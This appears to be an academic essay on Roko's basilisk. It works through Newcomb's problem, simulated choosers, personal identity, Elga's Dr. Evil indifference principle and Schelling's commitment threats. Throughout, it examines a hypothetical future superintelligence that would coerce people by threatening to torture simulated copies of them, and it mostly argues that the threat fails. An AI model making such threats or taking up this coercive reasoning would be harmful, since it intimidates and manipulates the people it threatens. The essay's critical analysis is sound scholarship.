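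For a choice to be a Newcomb problem, the predictor needs a good record, and the chooser must also believe, given everything she knows about herself, that the predictor is as likely to be right about her as about anyone else. Neal discusses a story by Viger, Hefer and Viger in which a game-show oracle asks a contestant only whether she is a graduate student in philosophy. She is, and she takes both boxes and finds the closed one empty. Neal thinks she chose well, although the story seems to make her look foolish. She knew that nearly all philosophy students take both boxes, so she could work out before choosing that the closed box was empty, and even an evidential theorist would have taken both.

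A category predictor therefore has to keep its categories secret, or use facts such as brain volume that people don't know about themselves. Neal calculates that, in a long series of such cases, a chooser who knows nothing that sets her category apart from the others should accept that the announced accuracy applies to her. Private knowledge is harder to deal with, because someone who has just thought of a new and clever argument for taking both boxes may well doubt that the predictor allowed for it.

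### The case for two boxes, and Ahmed's answer

To defend two-boxing against a category predictor, Neal starts with the smoking lesion problem, where nearly everyone agrees that the person should smoke. Evidential theorists often reach the same answer through the tickle defence. The smoker can already feel her craving, which is evidence that she probably has the lesion, so lighting a cigarette gives her no further evidence of it. Neal blocks this defence by supposing that everyone has the same craving and the same beliefs, and that the lesion instead affects how people make decisions, so that those who have it are more likely to use a rule such as CDT. The smoker now has no sign of the lesion before she decides, and her decision is itself evidence that she has it. Neal thinks she should still smoke, because smoking still has no effect on whether she gets cancer.

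His next case is an impersonal version of Newcomb's problem, in which the predictor makes one prediction for everybody. If most people take one box, the predictor fills every closed box, and if most take both, the predictor leaves every closed box empty. Each chooser knows the size of the majority, say 80%, but not which choice the majority makes. If she considers herself typical, her own choice is evidence about the majority's, so an evidential theorist takes one box.

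"Why aren't you rich?" is no longer a good objection to two-boxing here, because either everyone in a town finds a million dollars or nobody does, and the two-boxers always leave with 1,000 dollars more than the one-boxers beside them. A one-boxer can still point out that a town full of one-boxers is richer than a town full of two-boxers, but no single resident can decide which kind of town she lives in.

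Ordinary category prediction is similar, except that the predictor treats different groups differently. Upbringing, genes, books and many other things may have influenced both the chooser and the earlier people whose choices the predictor studied. Neal argues that if the chooser knew exactly which of these things had influenced them, she would take both boxes, whatever the influences were, so she should also take both when she doesn't know.

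Arif Ahmed, a philosopher who defends EDT, rejects this last step. He was answering Pollock's earlier version of the argument, in which a single gene makes the prediction possible and the chooser can pay for a genetic test. Pollock reasoned that she would take both boxes whatever the test showed, so she should save her money and take both boxes now. In a passage from 2014 that Neal quotes, Ahmed replies that she faces different problems before and after the test. Her choice is evidence of what the closed box contains before the test but not afterwards, because by then she already knows the contents. She can therefore consistently take one box without the test and both boxes with it. Claiming that this change in the evidence makes no practical difference would assume that EDT is wrong.

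Ahmed's answer succeeds as a defence, because the step from "I would take both boxes whatever I learned" to "I should take both boxes now" repeats the dominance argument, which an evidential theorist has already rejected. Neal replies with an example about the lesion that affects decisions. It seems to him that an evidential theorist would pay to find out whether she had the lesion and then smoke whatever the answer was, which he considers clearly irrational. She would do this only if paying were a sign that she doesn't have the lesion, which is plausible in his story because followers of CDT would not pay. If paying were no sign either way, a plain evidential theorist would refuse even a free test, for the same reason that she pays not to look into the box in Wells's example. Both results are awkward for EDT, but neither is a contradiction.

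Category prediction also causes trouble for functional decision theory. A functional theorist takes one box because the predictor has a model of her, but a category predictor has no such model, so Neal suggests that she should perhaps take both boxes. She would then usually leave with 1,000 dollars, as a causal theorist would, and could no longer claim that her theory succeeds where CDT fails. She might instead reason that earlier participants used a similar decision function, so if hers had a different output, they would have chosen differently too, but Neal finds this rather extravagant.

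### Simulating the chooser

Neal thinks a predictor could not reach an accuracy such as 0.9999 just by sorting people into categories. Some people waver, and their choice may depend on whether an old memory comes to mind or a pencil lead breaks while they are doing a sum. To predict what these people will choose, the predictor would have to simulate their thoughts in detail, along with the room around them.

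This is plausible for people who waver but less so for people with settled opinions. A single question would be enough to predict the choice of a philosopher who has defended two-boxing in print. But she would know this about herself and could guess that her closed box was empty, so she would not face a true Newcomb problem. Neal's claim is about a predictor that has to be right about nearly everyone, including people who do not yet know what they will do.

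The computer scientist Scott Aaronson had made a similar argument in a 2005 blog post, *Dude, it's like you read my mind*. He called the task of predicting the choice "you-complete", meaning that anyone who could do it could predict everything else about you. He reasoned that a chooser can base her decision on anything in her mind. In his example, she remembers a camp counsellor she disliked, counts the letters in a few words connected with him, and takes one box because the total is odd. To foresee this, a predictor must reproduce both the memory and the counting. Aaronson concluded that the predictor's simulation would be so detailed that it would literally be a copy of the chooser. She can't then tell whether she is the original or the copy, and pinching herself won't help, because the copy does the same.

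One of Aaronson's readers objected that the predictor might need to model only a small part of the brain, since it only has to foresee one choice. Aaronson answered that the choice *could* depend on any part of the brain. The same reader then raised a better objection. If Aaronson's solution became famous, the predictor would only need to check whether a person had read it and agreed with it. That would be prediction by category again, and taking both boxes would be the better choice. Aaronson joked about this objection but did not answer it.

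He returned to the argument in 2013. In the meantime, Neal (2006) had also discussed simulated choosers, in *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning*. That paper is mostly about anthropic reasoning, the study of what to conclude from being one observer among many possible ones. Lewis came close to the idea in 1979, when he gave a replica of the chooser as his leading example of a predictor, but Neal remarks that Lewis did not consider that the person deliberating might *be* the replica.

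This possibility changes the problem for a causal theorist. If she is the real person, the closed box is already full or empty, and she gains 1,000 dollars by taking both. If she is the simulation, the predictor has not filled the box yet and will do so only if she takes the closed box alone. Taking only that box then *causes* the real person to receive a million dollars.

| | If she is the real person | If she is the simulation |
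|---|---|---|
| Effect of taking one box instead of two on the real person's winnings | −1,000 | +1,000,000 |

Neither choice is now better in every case, so the dominance argument no longer applies, and she has to weigh the two possibilities. Her position is one of self-locating uncertainty, because she does not know which of two people with the same experiences she is. If each is equally likely, taking one box gains the real person, on average,

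½ × 1,000,000 − ½ × 1,000 = 499,500 dollars.

CDT therefore recommends one-boxing. The predictor's accuracy does not enter this calculation, because a causal theorist counts only the effects of her own choice, not what it suggests about the other chooser's choice. One-boxing is better whenever the probability that she is the simulation is more than 1 in 1,001.

The calculation depends on some large assumptions. Neal assumes functionalism, the view that whether a system has a mind depends on what it does, not what it is made of. On this view, a detailed enough simulation is conscious. If simulations had no experiences, a conscious chooser would know she was not one, and Neal would then treat the case like category prediction and take both boxes.

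CDT recommends taking one box only if the simulated chooser also cares about the real person. The predictor will presumably switch the simulation off soon after the decision, so she will never spend the money herself. If she would be indifferent to the real person's winnings, she should choose as though she were real, and CDT again recommends both boxes. Neal considers such indifference bizarre, since the simulation's thoughts are nearly the same as the real person's and she can never be sure that she isn't the real person. He adds that everyone changes from minute to minute, so a chooser who cared only about her present self would have no reason to care about her own future. But a person may have reasons to care about her own future that do not extend to a copy. Neal's argument is also about whether a copy would care about the original, while the basilisk argument depends on the original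 caring about the copy.

Neal also grants that some people will say this is no longer Newcomb's problem, because the chooser isn't sure that her choice comes after the prediction. If they are right, he says, Newcomb's problem with a nearly perfect predictor is impossible. He leaves aside the worry that the real game might not exist and the simulation might be running with nobody to receive the money.

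A predictor with imperfect simulations might run several and follow the majority. Nozick's rule against choosing by chance would prevent the chooser from exploiting this, but Neal sees no good reason for the rule and drops it. Suppose the predictor runs three simulations, and the real person and each simulation independently take one box with probability p. If p is slightly below 1, the real person occasionally gets an extra 1,000 dollars, while the majority of the simulations almost always take one box. The best value of p is about 0.99983, and the real person then wins 1,000,000.08 dollars on average.

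A gain of eight cents has no practical importance, but Neal concludes from it that the real and simulated choosers may choose differently. If they were a single person who had to make the same choice every time, choosing at random could not help.

### How far this rescue of CDT extends

The simulation argument lets a causal theorist take one box without giving up CDT. In *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) investigated more generally when a causal theorist with suitable beliefs about who she might be will follow the best policy she could have adopted in advance.

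One of their examples is a predictor that is 75% accurate. If a coin lands heads, it fills the closed box at random. If the coin lands tails, it simulates the chooser and fills the box only if the simulation takes one box. Philosophers disagree about what probability the chooser should give to being the simulation. The case resembles the Sleeping Beauty problem, in which a person wakes once or twice depending on a coin toss and can't tell whether she has woken before. "Halfers" still give heads a probability of one half after waking, which makes the probability of being the simulation one quarter. "Thirders" count the expected number of people in the chooser's position and arrive at one third. Neal had sided with the thirders in 2006. CDT recommends taking one box on either view, with an expected gain over taking both of $249,250 for a halfer and about $332,667 for a thirder.

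The two views differ more when the predictor is barely better than chance. A predictor of this kind has to run a simulation with probability 2R − 1 to be accurate with probability R, so for a thirder the odds that she is the simulation are 2R − 1 to 1. Taking one box is worthwhile when 2R − 1 exceeds 0.001, which gives R > 0.5005, exactly the threshold from the evidential sum. A halfer needs an accuracy of about 0.501. The thirder's version of CDT agrees with the best advance policy at every level of accuracy, as an earlier result by Piccione and Rubinstein implies it should when all the dependence comes from exact copies.

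Cooper and colleagues extend this result to cases in which something else depends on the chooser's policy, such as a twin who thinks in a similar but not identical way. If the twin's behaviour follows a suitable polynomial in p, the chooser can treat it as though it came from a fixed number of simulations of her. If it only varies continuously with p, simulation models can approximate it as closely as she likes. Cooper and colleagues also give a rule for assigning probabilities without mentioning simulations, which applies when the dependence is smooth. In that case, the best advance policy is always one that CDT allows, though CDT may allow others too. When the dependence is merely continuous, the chooser can always pick one policy that CDT allows in each approximate model so that these policies approach the best ones as the models improve.

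Their methods fail when the dependence jumps. Nozick's rule about coin tosses creates such a jump, since even a tiny deliberate chance of taking both boxes leaves the closed one empty. In some cases with a jump, a causal theorist can't have any reasonable beliefs about which chooser she is that would always lead her to allow the best policy.

Cooper and colleagues suggest that the chooser should perhaps identify with anything she believes will act exactly as she does, which would be a reason to think she might be inside the predictor. The mathematics does not show that she should think this. The suggestion is hard to accept for a predictor that uses categories, because a table of percentages does not deliberate and gives the same result for everyone in a category. If such a predictor were 75% accurate, Neal would take both boxes, even though the approach of Cooper and colleagues would allow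 a causal theorist to take one. The accuracy is the same on both accounts, so it can't settle which is right.

### Infallible predictors and backward causation

Nozick thought Newcomb's problem was puzzling only when the predictor was almost certain to be right, and he presumed that everyone would take both boxes if its accuracy were 0.6. Neal doubts this, and many philosophers now discuss the problem with a predictor that is 90% accurate.

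The expected values do not change abruptly as the predictor's accuracy reaches 1. At 0.9999, the evidential sum gives 999,900 dollars for one box and 1,100 for both. At 1, it gives 1,000,000 and 1,000. For a causal theorist, taking both boxes is worth 1,000 dollars more than taking one in each case. But at 1, two of the four results in the table, 1,001,000 dollars and nothing, become impossible, so the chooser seems to be choosing directly between a million and a thousand.

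A causal theorist can reply that the table describes what *would* happen if she chose differently, which does not depend on how often the predictor is wrong. Even if a barometer has always fallen before a storm, holding its needle up will not prevent the next storm. Someone who takes both boxes when the predictor is 99.99% accurate, but only one when it is 100% accurate, has to explain why a one-in-ten-thousand chance of error matters so much.

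Nobody could be certain of having met an infallible predictor, which is one reason Neal leaves that case out. In Aaronson's version, the predictor has played hundreds of games without a mistake. But a predictor that is right 999 times in 1,000 has a 74% chance of making no errors in 300 games. An unbroken record is useful mainly as a clue to the predictor's method. If Neal is right that only simulation could produce such a record, it gives the chooser a reason to think she may be a simulation.

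A predictor's high accuracy is not evidence of backward causation, though people often conclude from it that the choice must affect the earlier filling of the box. Both of Neal's methods achieve their accuracy through causes that come before their effects. With categories, earlier influences affect both the chooser and the people whose choices the predictor studied. With simulation, the simulated choice comes first and the predictor fills the box afterwards. Nozick explicitly excluded backward causation. Schmidt nevertheless argued in 1998 that a highly accurate predictor is best understood as a case of it, but Neal points out that nothing in Schmidt's own scenario causes anything earlier in the ordinary sense. Aaronson presented his argument as a way to take one box while believing that the future does not affect the past.

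In the basilisk argument, the same error makes the future punisher seem to pressure the target backward in time. Only her present belief about what the punisher will do could move her to help.

### What the punisher could know about the target

The punisher needs a detailed model of the target only if no records of her actions survive, if it wants to know whether a threat could have changed what she did, or if it wants to build a copy of her.

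To simulate a person accurately, the predictor would first have to measure her. Classical physics would allow it to do this to any precision, but quantum physics does not. Under the no-cloning theorem, nothing can duplicate an unknown quantum state without disturbing it, so a perfect simulation of a human being is impossible even in principle. An imperfect one might be enough if thinking depends only on coarser features of the brain, but nobody knows whether it does. Neal's guess, which he describes as only somewhat informed, is that a simulation could be conscious and very similar to the original, yet for some people still have a significant chance of choosing differently.

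In the favourable conditions Neal imagines, the chooser is alive, the predictor can examine her brain, and she then deliberates in a sealed room whose contents the predictor knows. If the target died long before the punisher existed, the punisher would have only what she left behind, such as letters, photographs, online posts and perhaps DNA. Many possible people, with different memories and private doubts, could have left the same traces. Even a superintelligence that drew every conclusion the evidence supports could not tell these people apart. It could build someone who fits the traces, but it would not know how closely she resembled the target.

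This kind of judgment is closer to category prediction than to simulation. The category is very narrow, only people who would have left these traces, but the punisher is still inferring what one person did from what similar people tend to do. A causal theorist therefore still has no reason to help.

For an evidential theorist, the punisher's accuracy matters less than it seems to. Suppose it is 77% accurate at judging whether people helped, as in Neal's example with two categories. In the running example, helping is then worthwhile only if q, the probability of a punisher that can and would punish her, exceeds 1,000 ÷ (0.54 × 1,000,000), or about 1 in 540. Even if a nearly perfect reconstruction of the target raised the accuracy to 99.99%, the cut-off would fall only to about 1 in 1,000, slightly more than half its earlier value.

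The target might instead wonder whether she is herself a simulation that the punisher is running to judge her. Her choice would then affect how the punisher classified her, but it could not help create the punisher, which must already exist to run the simulation. She could have only her own treatment, or that of another copy, to worry about. In Newcomb's problem, by contrast, the simulated choice can bring about the result the chooser wants, because the simulation runs before the predictor fills the box.

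### What the target could know about the punisher

The threat depends on the target's forecast of the punisher, and she can use neither of Neal's methods to make it. Category prediction requires a record of what similar agents have done, and there are no past superintelligences to observe. She could look at human blackmailers or existing computer programs, but she has no evidence that the punisher will be typical of either. Simulation requires a powerful enough computer and a design to simulate, and a real target, unlike Alice, has no design to work from. She can only reason in general terms about what such an agent would have a motive to do.

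Exact prediction would be much easier if the chooser were software. Neal points out that digital computers are built so that their contents can be copied, whatever quantum effects occur in the hardware. If a program deliberates in an artificial environment with no outside input, a predictor could run a duplicate on a faster machine and learn the program's choice before the program makes it. Neal distinguishes this from the standard Newcomb problem, which is about human decisions. He is unsure whether the right choice for a program would also be right for a person, or even whether two identical runs would be two conscious beings or one.

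The punisher would presumably be software, so anyone who had its code and controlled its inputs could predict exactly what it would do. The target can't do this, because she has to decide whether to help before the code exists.

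## Checking whether harm to a simulated copy is harm to you

The threat to torture a simulated copy of the target could motivate her in two ways. She might expect the copy to suffer after her death and want to prevent it. Or she might suspect that she already *is* the copy, running on the punisher's computer, and that the pain will be her own. Popular accounts often conflate the two, but the first depends on her relationship to the copy, and the second on how sure she can be that she isn't the copy.

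### A copy made after your death

If the target is certain she is the original, whether she should fear the copy's torture as her own depends partly on what makes someone the same person over time.

Many philosophers think that a person lasts as long as her psychology does. On this view, which goes back to John Locke, you are the child in an old photograph because an overlapping chain of memories, intentions and character traits connects the two of you. A faithful simulation could be the next link in such a chain, so a target who holds this view might expect to die and then wake up in the punisher's simulation. But two simulations could both be the next link, and they can't both be her, since they are two people. Defenders of the view therefore usually add that the chain must not branch. Under that condition, a punisher that made a thousand copies would be torturing a thousand people, none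 of them the target. Even a single copy creates a branch if the punisher models it on the target at thirty, when she was deciding whether to help, and she went on to live to eighty.

Other philosophers think that a person is a living body, or at least a particular brain. Bernard Williams argued for this kind of view in 1970 with a thought experiment in which someone will torture you tomorrow, after first replacing your memories with another person's. Most people would still dread the torture, which suggests that they expect to be the one who suffers it, even without their memories. A simulation contains no part of the target's body, so on this view the punisher would be torturing somebody else.

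Derek Parfit, in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), argued that identity matters less than it seems. He imagined surgeons transplanting each half of a person's brain into a different body, with each half carrying all of her memories and character. If only one half survived, she would have survived. If both survive, neither can be her, yet she has lost nothing she had in the first case. Parfit concluded that we have reason to care about psychological connection rather than identity, and a person can be connected in this way to several people at once. He thought that being destroyed and replaced by an exact replica is about as good as ordinary survival. By the same reasoning, a target should fear for an exact copy about as much as for her own future, however many copies there are.

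The copy in the basilisk argument would probably not be exact. Parfit distinguished versions of his view by what must cause the resemblance: the continued existence of the brain, any reliable process, or anything at all. If the punisher has to guess most of the target's memories from letters and photographs, only the last version applies, and only to the extent that the guesses are right.

A target who cares about the copy to some degree can include this in the running example. Let w be the weight she gives to the copy's suffering, where 1 means that she minds it as much as her own. With a 90% accurate punisher, EDT favours helping when

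q × 0.8 × w × 1,000,000 > 1,000.

If w is 1, the cut-off for q is 1 in 800, as before. If she minds the copy's suffering a tenth as much as her own, it rises to 1 in 80. If w is 0.00125 or less, she has no reason to help even if the punisher is certain to exist.

She may instead care about the copy as she would about any stranger in pain. This is a good reason to want to prevent its torture, but it doesn't depend on the copy resembling her. The punisher could just as well threaten to torture people who have nothing in common with her, as an ordinary hostage-taker might.

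### Dr. Evil and his duplicate

The second claim can frighten someone who doesn't care about copies. Stuart Armstrong described an AI making a similar threat in February 2010, some months before Roko's post, but the standard philosophical treatment is older. *Defeating Dr. Evil with self-locating belief* (Elga, 2004) describes a villain in an impregnable battlestation on the Moon who is about to destroy the Earth. The Philosophy Defense Force, which never sends false or misleading messages, writes to tell him that it has just created a duplicate of him, called Dup. Dup lives in a replica of the battlestation in the Force's laboratory and has exactly the same experiences as Dr. Evil, so he is reading the message too. The Force will torture Dup unless he surrenders within ten minutes, in which case it will treat him well.

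Elga thinks Dr. Evil would be mistaken to reason that he knows who he is and so needn't worry about what happens to Dup. Before the message arrived, Dr. Evil was confident that only one person had ever been in his state of mind. Now he knows that two people are in it. Both remember growing up as a young evil mastermind, but for one of them that memory is misleading, so Dr. Evil can't use it to tell which of them he is.

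Elga compares him to O'Leary, a man locked in the boot of his car who knows that he will wake at one o'clock, forget it, and wake again at two. When O'Leary wakes, he can't conclude that it is one o'clock just because he remembers no earlier awakening, since he would remember none at two either.

The general principle is Elga's indifference principle, which requires equal credence, or degree of belief, in similar centred worlds. A centred world is a complete way the world might be, with one person and one time marked as "me, now". Two centred worlds are similar if they differ only in which person or time is marked, and the marked people can't tell their situations apart from the inside. Dr. Evil should therefore give a probability of one half to being Dup. He doesn't think his plans are worth such a risk of torture, so he should surrender.

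The principle rules out a default bias only between people you already believe exist in your own world, and this limit matters for the basilisk. You need not take seriously the idea that you are a brain in a vat in a world with no ordinary human being like you. That would be a different possible world, and Elga allows a strong default bias against it.

### The argument for equal credence

Elga supports the principle with a coin toss. Al goes to sleep knowing that researchers will toss a coin with a 10% chance of heads and will duplicate him however it lands. When he wakes, he may be Al or the duplicate, and the coin may have landed heads or tails. Elga makes three claims about Al's credence in heads:

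- It should be 10%.
- It should stay at 10% if he learns that he is Al, because the toss had no influence on the duplication.
- It should also stay at 10% if he learns that *either* he is Al and the coin landed heads *or* he is the duplicate and it landed tails.

The second claim implies that "heads and Al" is one-ninth as likely as "tails and Al", and the third implies that it is one-ninth as likely as "tails and duplicate". The two tails cases are therefore equally likely, and each gets half of the 90% for tails, or 45%. "Heads and Al" gets one-ninth of 45%, or 5%, which leaves 5% for "heads and duplicate". Al therefore gives 50% to being Al and 50% to being the duplicate.

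The third claim is the controversial one. To defend it, Elga imagines that the researchers wake only Al if the coin lands heads and only the duplicate if it lands tails, leaving the other in a coma. Al gave heads a probability of 10% before going to sleep, and Elga thinks Al learns nothing about the coin by waking. If Al could trust his memory of being Al, he should wake up and announce, "I made it!", but the duplicate would have the same memory and announce the same thing.

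Azhar, Guth and Namjoo (2021), in *A Bayesian View on the Dr. Evil Scenario*, object that this reasoning is circular. Suppose that Al, knowing only that the researchers have duplicated him, is 90% confident of being the original. When he wakes in the coma version, he learns that his identity settles how the coin landed. By Bayes' theorem, his credence in heads should then be

(0.9 × 0.1) ÷ (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9) = 0.5.

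It stays at 10% only if he starts out with equal credence in being either man, which is what the argument was supposed to establish. Elga replied to them that the third claim could stand as an undefended premise if it is plausible on its own. They don't find it plausible, but they still consider indifference a reasonable default when nothing favours either identity. They also agree that Dr. Evil should surrender if he fears torture more than he enjoys his plans.

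### Critics of indifference

Weatherson (2005), in *Should We Respond to Evil With Indifference?*, had already rejected the coma step for a different reason. He distinguishes risk, where we have good grounds for a particular probability (a spin of a roulette wheel), from uncertainty, where we don't (a nuclear attack on an American city this century). The question "Am I Al or the duplicate?" seems to him uncertain, and nothing in the story provides a probability for either answer.

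An event with a known probability can also become uncertain. In Weatherson's example, Jane knows that Mack picks a horse by rolling a die, and she knows nothing about the six horses. At first, she thinks the probability that the die landed on two is one in six. Then she hears Mack celebrating a win. She now knows that the die landed on two if and only if horse two won, and she has no idea how good horse two is. Similarly, when Al wakes in the coma version, the result of the coin toss becomes as uncertain to him as his identity.

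Weatherson would let Al use a range of probabilities, such as 0.4 to 0.6 or even 0 to 1. If Al gives both identities the same range, he treats them alike without claiming that each has a probability of exactly one half. Builes answers in *Center Indifference and Skepticism* (2024) that any range is arbitrary, except perhaps the whole of 0 to 1. But someone who uses that range can't count as more confident that 2 + 2 = 4 than that he is Al.

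This disagreement need not change a decision about torture. In the running example, helping is the better choice whenever the probability of being the victim is above 1 in 1,000. Every value between 0.4 and 0.6 is far above that. The decision is unclear only if the range extends almost to zero.

Weatherson also objects that indifference leads to paradoxes. If Dr. Evil makes infinitely many duplicates of someone and numbers them, each number must get the same probability. That probability has to be zero, so the probabilities add up to zero instead of one. Builes avoids this by restricting the principle to worlds with finitely many candidates. If there are n candidates, each gets a probability of 1/n.

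But a second case of Weatherson's raises a problem for finite numbers too. Dr. Evil rolls a fair die and tortures Odysseus if it lands on six. Otherwise, he makes two duplicates of Odysseus and rolls again, then either tortures both or duplicates each of them twice, and so on. Everyone awaiting a roll has a one-in-six chance of being tortured on it. Yet if the process stops after one round, Dr. Evil has tortured everyone, after two rounds two people out of three, and after three rounds four out of seven. The proportion is always above one half. Someone in this situation will therefore put his chance of torture above one half if he reasons from these totals, but at one in six if he reasons from the die. The conflict requires that the number of duplicates have no upper limit. A basilisk argument with a fixed number of copies avoids it, so the infinite cases do little to reassure the target.

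Another objection is that the original and her copy may have different evidence. Some philosophers, known as externalists, hold that when a person sees her hands, her evidence includes the fact that she has hands. A brain in a vat lacks this evidence, even though everything seems the same to it. Weatherson points out that these philosophers will reject Elga's principle. Builes accommodates them by applying indifference only to the people you might be, given your evidence, whatever the right theory of evidence is. If the externalists are right, the original may be entitled to rule out being a simulation, though her copy would mistakenly conclude the same about herself.

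The best positive reason for indifference is probably Builes's point about disagreement. Suppose you and another person have the same evidence, and one of you will soon face torture. If you think the other person is probably the victim, they will think the same about you, for the same reasons. The two of you would then disagree, but you would agree if you each considered both possibilities equally likely.

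Dogramaci, Goldstein and colleagues (2026), in *Indifference and Bias in Self-Locating Probability*, explore a middle position that gives less probability to being someone who is massively deceived, as a simulated person may be. They mainly worry about cosmological theories which imply that most minds with your evidence are momentary brains formed by chance. In one illustration, each deceived person gets a tenth of the probability of an undeceived one.

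Dogramaci and colleagues show that such a bias has a strange side effect. Suppose one undeceived person lives on Monday, and a fair coin then decides whether Tuesday's only inhabitant is deceived (heads) or not (tails). If you consider heads and tails equally likely given that it is Monday, the bias makes heads less likely than tails overall. With the tenfold discount, the probability of heads is 1.1 ÷ 3.1, or about 35%, before you have any evidence. They note that the usual answer to the Sleeping Beauty problem, one third for heads, has a similar structure, so the result is awkward but not decisive.

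In *Against Self-Location*, Adlam (2024) goes further and argues that no division of credence among exact duplicates is rationally compelling. No physical process puts "you" in one body instead of another, so once you know all the facts about the duplicates, your probabilities have no further fact to track. In one of her examples, experimenters make five copies of a sleeping woman, assign them the numbers 1, 1, 2, 4 and 10, and feed each in proportion to her number for a year. On waking, each copy must bet on her number. If the copies want as many of them as possible to win, they should all bet on 1. If they care more about heavier copies, they may all bet on 10. Their bets depend on whom they care about, and Adlam concludes that the credences serve as a "caring measure".

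If she is right, the second claim depends on the first. Dr. Evil, who doesn't care about duplicates, could set his credence in being Dup to zero without making a mistake in reasoning. This is easier to accept for a bet, where the copies can aim for a good combined payoff, than for torture. Dup follows the same policy and also sets his credence in being Dup to zero, but he will still be in pain in ten minutes.

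### One copy or a thousand

Suppose that the target accepts indifference and is certain that there are N simulated copies of her in exactly her state of mind. She is one of N + 1 people and gives a probability of N/(N + 1) to being a copy. The punisher watches the copies directly, so it makes no mistakes about what they do, and it tortures each one that refuses to help. Helping still costs 1,000 dollars, and refusing has an expected cost of

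N/(N + 1) × 1,000,000.

With a tenfold bias against being deceived, the probability falls to 0.1N/(0.1N + 1).

| Copies (N) | Probability of being a copy | Expected cost of refusing | Expected cost with a tenfold bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 500,000 | about 91,000 |
| 9 | 0.9 | 900,000 | about 474,000 |
| 999 | 0.999 | 999,000 | about 990,000 |

One copy is enough to make helping worthwhile in either column. The threat also does not depend on a theory of personal identity. According to *Objective Probability and the Mind-Body Relation* (2017), duplicates with identical experiences can be one person with a body in several parts, and that person splits when the parts come to see different things. In the paper's version of the story, Dr. Evil has two matching bodies on Earth and one on the Moon, and the paper still suggests a credence of two thirds that he will open the door onto an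 Earth landscape.

The calculation changes a lot when the target is unsure whether the copies exist. Let q now be the probability, judged before she considers who she might be, that a punisher is running N copies of her and is willing to torture them. The indifference principle compares people within one world, so it doesn't determine how to weigh a world with many copies against a world with none. Halfers and thirders disagree here as they do about Sleeping Beauty. For a halfer, the probability of being a copy is qN/(N + 1), which never exceeds q. For a thirder, it is qN/(1 + qN), which approaches 1 as N grows.

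If q is 1 in 1,000 and N is 1,000, a halfer puts her probability of being a copy at just under 1 in 1,000, and refusing costs her slightly less than helping. A thirder puts it at one half, and refusing costs her 500,000 dollars. *Foundational puzzles on quantum universality* (2026) sides with the thirders but calls it "somewhat unsettling" that indifference favours situations with many duplicates. In the basilisk argument, a thirder can make the threat as strong as she likes by imagining more copies, unless she lowers q as N grows.

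Elga was uneasy about large numbers too. Dr. Evil could have protected himself in advance by filling his battlestation with hundreds of brains in vats, all in the same state of mind as his own, and arranging to have them tortured if they surrendered. When the message arrived, he would think he was probably one of those brains and refuse to surrender. The Force could respond with thousands of brains, and Dr. Evil with millions. Elga disliked the idea that the fate of the Earth might depend on this "brain race", but he kept his principle.

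### If you are the copy, what could helping achieve?

The Philosophy Defense Force already exists and has made Dup, a copy of Dr. Evil. It tells Dr. Evil this in a message he knows to be true. It wants the real Dr. Evil to surrender, and he still can. The basilisk's target has received no message and must infer from the argument that there are copies.

The copies would also have to match her exactly. If the punisher reconstructs her from scattered traces, the copy's memories will differ from the original's. Someone with her present memories is then either an original whose copy remembers something else, or a copy whose original remembered something else. These cases belong to different possible worlds, so the indifference principle does not apply, and she may keep the default bias that lets her dismiss the possibility that she is a brain in a vat. An enormous number of varied reconstructions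 might include an exact match by luck, but that adds another assumption.

Time may also matter, because Dr. Evil and Dup are alive together, while the target and her copies may live decades apart. Builes argues that how the indifference principle applies depends on one's view of time. If only the present exists, there may be no single possible world that contains both the target and her later copies, and then the principle would not require her to think she is equally likely to be any of them.

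Suppose she sets all this aside and thinks she is probably a copy. Her donation is simulated money going to a simulated institute, and it can't help create a punisher that is already running her. Complying could still spare her the torture if the punisher treats each copy according to what that copy does. Because her choice would cause this, even a causal theorist would comply. She might also protect somebody else. If the punisher runs her only to find out what the original was like, and then punishes the original or a second copy, her choice has the same kind of effect as the choice made by Neal's simulated chooser. An evidential theorist may add that her compliance is evidence that the original helped too, and welcome this if she is glad that the superintelligence arrived early.

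The usual mistake is to count the copy's suffering as one's own under the first claim while relying on the second. Take a single copy and a punisher that is certain to exist. A target who identifies with the copy counts its torture as a loss of 1,000,000 dollars. She then notices that she has a one-half chance of *being* the copy and adds another 500,000. But there is only one torture. If she is the original, it happens to the copy, and she should give it the weight w. If she is the copy, it happens to her. The expected loss is

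½ × w × 1,000,000 + ½ × 1,000,000,

which is 1,000,000 if she cares about the copy as much as herself and 500,000 if she doesn't care about it at all.

A similar confusion is to imagine that the same person both helps build the punisher and feels the torture. Neither the original nor any copy does both. In the first claim, the target's help can bring the punisher about, but the torture happens to a copy after her death. In the second, she may be the one tortured, but only the original's help can bring the punisher about. With 999 copies, she is almost certainly in danger, and her donation has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being real.

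The punisher could still benefit from her uncertainty about whether she is the original or a copy. If the original and the copies reason alike, and fear of being a copy makes them all comply, the original helps too. But the original has finished acting before the punisher can make any copies, so torturing a copy that refuses will not bring the punisher any more money.

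## Checking whether the punisher has a reason to carry out the threat

The most common objection to the basilisk argument is that the punisher would gain nothing by punishing. Like a causal Bob, a punisher that follows CDT would not spend resources hurting people who have already made their choices. In a 2014 Reddit comment, which LessWrong's encyclopedia entry *Roko's basilisk* reproduces, Yudkowsky called this the most blatant obstacle to the argument.

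Many ordinary threats have the same weakness, and people sometimes make them work anyway. Economists and philosophers studied how this happens long before 2010, mostly with wage disputes and nuclear weapons in mind.

### Threats that nobody wants to carry out

Some threats only give information. A shopkeeper who warns that she will match a competitor's price cut is describing what she would want to do anyway. In *An Essay on Bargaining*, Schelling (1956) was more interested in threats that the threatener would have no incentive to carry out, either before the event or after it, such as threats to ram a car that won't give way or to call a costly strike over a few cents an hour. A person who makes such a threat may still have a reason to bind himself to it, because the threat is more likely to work the more certain he is to carry it out, and he never has to carry out a threat that works.

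Schelling's clearest example of binding oneself involves a price rather than a threat. A buyer values a house at $20,000 and wants to pay $16,000. If he just says he won't go higher, the seller has little reason to believe him. But suppose he first makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Buying at $17,000 would then leave him $2,000 worse off than walking away. Once he shows the seller the bet, the seller can either accept $16,000 or lose the sale.

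A threatener can bind himself in similar ways, for example by signing a contract or by handing the matter to an agent whose pay depends on carrying out the threat. Schelling compares these devices to the legal doctrine of the "last clear chance", which concerns who was last able to prevent an accident. If a driver speeds up until he can't stop and lets the other driver see this, she has the last clear chance to prevent a crash, so she has to give way.

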